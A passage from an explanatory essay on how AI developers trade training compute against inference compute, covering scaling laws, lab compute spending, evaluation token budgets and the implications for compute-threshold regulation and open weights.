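Developers already make this trade. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* notes that Llama-2-7B trained on 2 trillion tokens and Google's Gemma-7B on 6 trillion. These are about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter, or 14 and 43 times the usual recommendation. (The paper describes the larger numbers as multiples of the recommended ratio, but they are the numbers of tokens per parameter.)

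### The Train-to-Test laws

Sardana and colleagues assumed one attempt per query. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, from April 2026, adds repeated sampling, which gives a small model another advantage because it can make more attempts for the same compute. Its Train-to-Test laws choose the number of parameters N, training tokens D and samples k together:

$$\min_{N,D,k} L(N,D,k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

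C_train is the training budget, and C_inf is the inference budget per token served, summed over the k samples. The researchers fitted two versions of the law. One adds a term for the number of samples to the Chinchilla loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Here E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is or how many samples it draws, and the other constants are fitted. The second version predicts pass@k directly and accounts for differences in success rate between questions.

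The fits use 106 checkpoints (saved models) with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on between about 50 million and 120 billion tokens. An existing collection supplied 85 of them, and the researchers trained the other 21 on far more tokens per parameter to test the laws' recommendations. Both versions of the laws recommended much smaller models and much longer training than Chinchilla does, at every training budget.

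When the researchers fitted the laws to the 85 older checkpoints alone, the loss version predicted the overtrained models' results with a relative error of 2.8%, and the pass@k version with an error of 8.4%. Both versions predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

They then compared the best overtrained model with the best Chinchilla-style model at the same training and inference budgets. The overtrained model scored higher on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached a pass@k of 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for one with 455 million. The budget allowed about 27 samples from the smaller model and about two from the larger one.

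Some of the other wins matter less. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%, so both models failed almost completely. The results also assume a perfect verifier. With a fallible one, 27 samples from a weak model would be less useful.

The overtrained models still performed better after supervised fine-tuning on three of the tasks, though the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat. The researchers link this drop to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. Their training did not include RL, so the laws don't show how using a smaller model would change the gains from RL. The evidence reported earlier is mixed, since Shen and colleagues found that RL gains depended more on pretraining tokens than on model size, while Khatri and colleagues got a higher RL ceiling from a larger model.

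Applying the laws to frontier models also requires a long extrapolation. The largest training run in the data used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the forecasts extend to 10²⁵, nearly 400,000 times more. Because the training and inference budgets are separate limits, the laws don't determine how to divide compute between them. That division still depends on the number of queries, which the objective doesn't include.

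### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A developer who multiplies today's inference cost by all the queries a model will ever answer may overestimate the lifetime bill. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that high inference costs don't persist, because reaching a given level of capability soon becomes much cheaper.

Its main example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million, a reduction by a factor of almost nine. The cost fell by a factor of only about three because GPT-5.2's price per token was higher.

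A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to a little over fivefold in a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI attributes the trend to smaller models that imitate larger ones, more concise reasoning, cheaper chips and better software for running models.

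These reductions could change the training budget considerably. Suppose queries arrive at a steady rate for two years while the cost of serving them falls fivefold a year. Lifetime inference then costs 30% of what it would at today's prices. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, this lowers the best RL budget from 1.4 × 10²⁴ to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

But part of Epoch AI's trend comes from trading training compute for inference compute. OpenAI had to train GPT-5.2, which is a different model from o4-mini. If additional training accounts for some of the fall in tokens, OpenAI paid for that part of the saving through training, and a developer should not subtract it from the cost of serving the older model. Only cheaper chips and better serving software reduce that cost without another training run.

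Hardware alone seems to explain only part of the fall in cost. Epoch AI estimates in *AI scaling*, a collection of its findings, that global capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the chips grew by a factor of 2.6. Capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8, well short of a fivefold fall in cost.

Epoch AI also gives reasons why the trend could slow or look better than it is. Models may need a minimum size to have strong general abilities. Models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so a benchmark may overstate how much cheaper the same ability has become in ordinary use.

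The total bill can rise even as the cost of old capabilities falls. Users move on to harder tasks, and the first models that can do those tasks often need long chains of thought and many tool calls. Epoch AI accepts that these initial costs can be significant. A company that always wants the newest capability pays the launch price each time, and later price drops mainly benefit people who can wait.

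Total spending on compute has risen steeply. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the cost of computing is falling quickly, but use is growing faster. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals combine training and inference, so they don't show how expensive an individual query or training run has become.

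A new model can cost less to use than the one it replaces. Anthropic says that its September 2026 model, Opus 5.5, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because it has a lower price and is more efficient.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. The company's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion of this, or 27%, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took up to $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

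Epoch AI has compiled earlier figures for Anthropic from press reports and for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents. In the table, R&D means research and development, including training.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference for users | R&D divided by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | about 2 |
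| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 implies $6.8 billion of compute, which is fairly close to the $7.33 billion in the company's prospectus, as reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

As Epoch AI's argument predicts, R&D and inference are within a factor of ten of each other, except at Z.ai. But R&D includes more than training the models that companies release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

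Counting only final runs makes the ratios to inference spending much lower. MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs, close to its inference bill. Z.ai spent about $23 million on them in the half-year, or 2.5 times its inference bill. If Anthropic's final runs took between 10% and 23% of its R&D compute in 2026, the range at the other three companies, they cost between 0.2 and 0.45 times as much as inference.

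The cost rule should count experiments as training if every larger final run requires proportionally more of them. If they instead produce better methods that the company will use for years, charging them all to the current model overstates its training cost. These estimates are in dollars, and the shares of FLOP could differ because experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

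The ratio of training to inference spending also depends on which periods are compared. A company trains a model before earning anything from it, so in a fast-growing company this year's training serves next year's larger number of users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about twice as much on R&D compute as on inference. Its R&D compute a year earlier, about $1.2 billion by Tom's Hardware's estimate, was only 0.4 times that inference bill.

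The filing is therefore compatible with Ord's claim that frontier developers spend more on deploying models than they did on training them. Anthropic spends less on inference than on total R&D compute, but probably more than it spent on the final training runs for the models its customers use.

Ord's suggested 3:1:2 ratio for pretraining, RL and inference would make total training twice inference. This matches Anthropic's ratio for the first half of 2026, but the match only weakly supports his rates, because the R&D figure includes experiments and Claude's work inside the company. The filing also doesn't separate RL from pretraining, so it can't be used to test the rule for RL alone.

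Anthropic may not have chosen its split freely either. It says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute and that it runs all its workloads on one shared pool. A chip shortage can keep the serving share low even when the company would like to sell more, whereas the cost rule assumes that a developer can buy enough compute for every expected query.

Anthropic kept buying compute despite the shortage. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. Given the half-year figure, third-quarter expenses were about $9.8 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined.

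OpenAI's own compute accounts would leave out some of the inference on its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for customers, and that Epoch AI does not track this compute separately. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these services until a renegotiation in April 2026, and now receives none. If OpenAI trains a model for longer so that it needs fewer tokens per answer, OpenAI pays for the training while Microsoft keeps the saving on the queries it serves. This gives OpenAI a reason to train less than the amount given by the cost rule, which minimizes the two companies' combined cost.

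## What extra inference compute adds to a released model

A model's weights stay fixed after release, but its performance still depends on how much compute someone uses on each problem. Developers choose default reasoning lengths that suit the prices their customers will pay, and evaluators stop each test at some token limit. A user with one important problem can go well past both by letting the model reason for longer, running it many times, or leaving an agent (a model that works through a task with tools such as a command line) running for days. The exchange rate converts the resulting gain into an equivalent amount of extra training.

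### What a hundredfold increase is worth

One order of magnitude of training compute replaces ρ orders of inference compute, so 100 times more inference matches $10^{2/\rho}$ times more training.

| ρ | Source of the rate | Training that 100 times more inference matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ord's reading of o1 | 10,000 times more RL |
| 1.18 | Jones, Hex | about 50 times more training |
| 1.5 | Ord's figure for pretraining | about 22 times more pretraining |

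The first row looks dramatic because RL gave o1 poor returns and made up only a small part of its training compute. RL curves also level off, so the developer might never have reached the same score through RL alone, regardless of the formula's result.

In a 2023 rule of thumb that predates reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most language tasks, one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute would save about one order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks that need sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, two to three orders would save about two. For tasks where checking an answer takes little compute, five to six would save three to four. These estimates put ρ between 1 and 2, so 100 times more inference would be worth 10 to 100 times more training. They excluded tasks that depend on specific facts or narrow skills such as rhyming.

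These ranges are relative to models like GPT-4, which answered without a long chain of thought. Reasoning models already use some of the extra inference by default, so users may have less to add.

The conversion also holds only while more inference still raises the score. If a model stops improving after ten times more inference, then at a ρ of 1.18 the gain is equivalent to about 7 times more training, and increasing inference to 100 times adds nothing.

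A weak verifier can cause such a plateau even when the model keeps finding new solutions. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, cites work by Brown and colleagues in which coverage rose as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude, while results from majority voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples.

### Comparing models by training compute

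A more recent estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It groups public benchmark results by the models' training compute and the number of tokens they used, then averages the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. (These appear to be totals for the whole test, not for one question.)

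The smaller training budget required 14 times more tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which gives a ρ of about 1.2. Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4 orders, but that doesn't match the token counts.

The rate is probably lower when measured in compute, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If both groups followed the Chinchilla recommendation, the models with more training compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller models would then need only about 4.5 times more inference compute, and ρ would be about 0.7.

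This comparison uses models from different companies and dates, not one model with a growing budget, so better data or newer methods could account for some of the difference. For most closed models, the training compute is an outside estimate.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and used about 9 times more training compute for the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, so giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Each model's gain is estimated from only two settings of reasoning effort, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

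Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores levelled off with more tokens in every half-year release period. On most benchmarks, though, newer models generally kept improving up to a larger token budget.

### Scores against token budgets

To measure how much a fixed model gains from extra inference compute, an evaluator has to vary only the inference budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with the same tools and instructions. It let the models submit answers repeatedly and raised the token limit well above the usual one. The last column of the table shows each average gain per tenfold increase in the token limit.

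| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
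| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the limit rose by a factor of only 1.4. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems, and the gains varied too much between models for the average to predict any one model's gain well.

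Cybersecurity tasks have shown some of the clearest gains. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

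AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a similar gain by time horizon, the length of task (in time taken by a skilled human) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, developers would have needed about 13 months to match the gain that existing models got from 20 times more tokens.

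Even these limits may be too low. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated company networks in April 2026, the model was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested a later version that leveled off on one of these networks, but only after completing most of the attack.

The extra tokens may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on offensive security tasks rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best defensive results within about 20 tool calls.

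In mathematics, an exact verifier removes the problem of choosing between answers. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved two problems (3%).

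At those limits, a complete run costs at most $20,400. Astra reportedly solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. If so, spending about 11 times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. The additional attempts may have differed in more than their budgets, so this comparison can't isolate the return on compute.

In a post on optimisation tasks, METR (2026) defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent that needs more than that may still be able to make the same improvement, but few people would have a reason to pay for the agent.

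### Separating the harness from the compute

A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, summarises its earlier work and controls when it tries again. A better harness can raise the model's score without more compute, and can also change the point at which extra compute stops helping.

On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, the score from a single attempt usually levels off as the attempt runs for longer. METR researchers expected the score from repeated attempts to level off too, but joelbkr recounts in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* that it kept rising as they collected more. A harness that starts one attempt after another and keeps the best could therefore keep raising the score past the point where a single attempt stalls. This works on RE-Bench because agents can usually see their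 own scores.

Feedback can have a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers after their first. This added 25 points when the harness indicated whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. The extra 16 points depend on feedback that a user with an unsolved problem may not be able to give. Even the 9-point gain requires someone to recognise a correct answer among the submissions, because the researchers gave credit if any of them was right.

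How a harness divides the budget also matters. Splitting the largest budget among ten separate attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models to show a decline there did better with one long attempt. HealthBench scores had looked flat with longer runs, but splitting the budget raised them from 50% to 78% on a pass-or-fail version of the scoring. A plateau under one harness is therefore weak evidence that more compute can't help.

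To separate the two effects, an evaluator can run the old and new harnesses over the same range of budgets. The gap between the curves at a given budget is the gain from the harness, and the rise along either curve is the gain from compute. AISI's study with Irregular used the same type of scaffold across models and still found that newer models made better use of large budgets. However, AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model.

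### Training the next model on expensive answers

A developer can improve its next model by running the current one with far more compute than most customers would pay for, selecting the best answers and training the new model to produce them with less reasoning. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes this use of inference during training from inference at deployment, which benefits only the person who pays for it.

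Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem only with 100 times its usual inference compute. For the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so solving a million of these problems takes 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training on the million solutions, at 10,000 tokens each, adds only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the new model can solve such problems with ordinary inference, the developer will have saved as much compute as it used for generation and training after about a million queries of this kind.

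The developer can then give the new model 100 times more inference and repeat the process, much as AlphaZero does with its searches. Ord calls the general method iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification uses extra inference to get better answers, and distillation trains a model to give those answers with less inference.

It is unclear how far this works for language models. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. But he warns that improvement could stop after a few rounds, that each round might need a larger model, or that the method might work only in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. As of October 2025, he had not seen a laboratory use repeated rounds successfully on language models.

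The *s1* experiment shows that one round of training on long reasoning can work. But a stronger model wrote the worked solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can keep improving by learning from its own long reasoning.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for repeated rounds are in place, mainly because generating data is getting cheaper. The cost of running one standard collection of benchmarks at a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate is fragile, because weighting the trends by their precision changes the factor to about 32,000, or to 27 if the score level that includes o1 is left out. Even a reliable figure would show only that the method is becoming affordable, and outsiders can't see whether laboratories are using it.

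### How much compute an evaluation needs

An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do for a determined user has to test it with a token budget that such a user could afford. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget could wrongly conclude that the model was below a danger threshold.

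At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost about $3,550, which a government institute can afford. Another hundredfold increase in tokens would raise the cost to $355,000 if agents used the whole allowance, so testing everything at the largest budget soon becomes impractical.

A fixed token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for estimating risk. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

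A low token limit can also hide progress between models. Over the past year, the trend in AISI's cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The smaller limit is still useful for some comparisons, because AISI found that without it, success rates on its narrow cyber tasks were too high to calculate a time horizon. Harder tasks would solve that problem without such a low limit.

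McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve and comparing models over the same range of budgets. They judge whether a curve has flattened by how much the last doubling of the token limit adds, and call the remaining growth weak if the gain is less than 0.3 points, equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the cyber tasks at 50 million tokens.

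AISI and Irregular also suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget for each attempt grows, the cost per success first falls because agents get enough time to finish, then rises because more of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. Beyond the minimum, starting again is cheaper than continuing. A user who needs only one success may still continue past that point, so the minimum is a better guide to efficient use than to the most a model can do.

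### Training-compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as did the Biden administration's executive order, which is no longer in force. These thresholds don't change when a user gives the model more inference compute.

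Ord describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. That is a ρ of 1.33. At the GPQA rate, the same jump would take about 3,000 times more tokens, but a rate measured over one order of magnitude may not hold for three. Villalobos and Atkinson expected savings that large only where answers are easy to check.

A jump of one order of magnitude is much easier. By their rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could use 10 to 100 times more inference compute to perform like a model at the EU threshold. An answer that normally costs $1 would cost $10 to $100. Few companies would pay that for a hundred million customer queries, but someone with a handful of valuable or dangerous tasks might.

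Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, therefore recommend that compute thresholds account for inference. They would generally treat two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. This is hard to apply because users choose their inference budgets after the model's release, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

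A regulator could avoid this by assuming the same large inference budget for every model. If it allowed for 100 times more inference and a ρ between 1 and 2, the EU threshold would fall to between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the current threshold at the end of 2024. A lower threshold would cover many more, including some that pose little risk however long they run.

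The best argument for keeping training compute thresholds is that models with more training also benefit from extra inference. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. Ord agrees that the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute. A threshold can therefore identify the models that most need testing, but regulators can't use it to judge what a determined user could do with a model just below it.

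Ord considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference compute, but this would make the rules less clear. Regulators could also rely more on capability tests with large inference budgets. The AI Act allows the EU to designate models based on capability, but SB 53 has no such provision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute.

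Developers can also train a model on answers that took a lot of inference compute to produce. Ord says that the AI Act would count this inference as training compute, but that its oversight begins only when a developer places the model on the EU market. A laboratory could therefore greatly improve a model for internal use before any outsider knew. A developer might also train a series of models that each learn from the last and each stay below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume that reusing a model in this way can reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten.

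MIRI's proposed international agreement would deal with this more directly. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Ruiloba Portilla finds that extra inference for users weakens the case for such limits only slightly, but considers repeated training on a model's own improved answers harder to dismiss.

### Open and stolen weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware. Ord argues that if performance depends heavily on inference, the weights alone become less valuable, because every user still has to pay for the compute. The same applies to a thief who wants to offer a stolen model to millions of customers.

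The conclusion reverses for someone who needs only a few answers. Ord's example is information that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons. With extra inference, more models can reach the required level of capability, including models that seemed harmless at their default settings, and the total cost may still be small.

While a company keeps a model's weights private, it can limit how long the model works and stop serving a suspicious customer. It loses both options once the weights are public. Users can then add better harnesses, or larger compute budgets as computing gets cheaper, so a pre-release test with a small budget may understate the risk for years.

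Compute still limits large-scale use. If each task needs 100 times more inference, a given stock of chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. But inference is easier to spread across many sites than training is, so Ord expects data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective.
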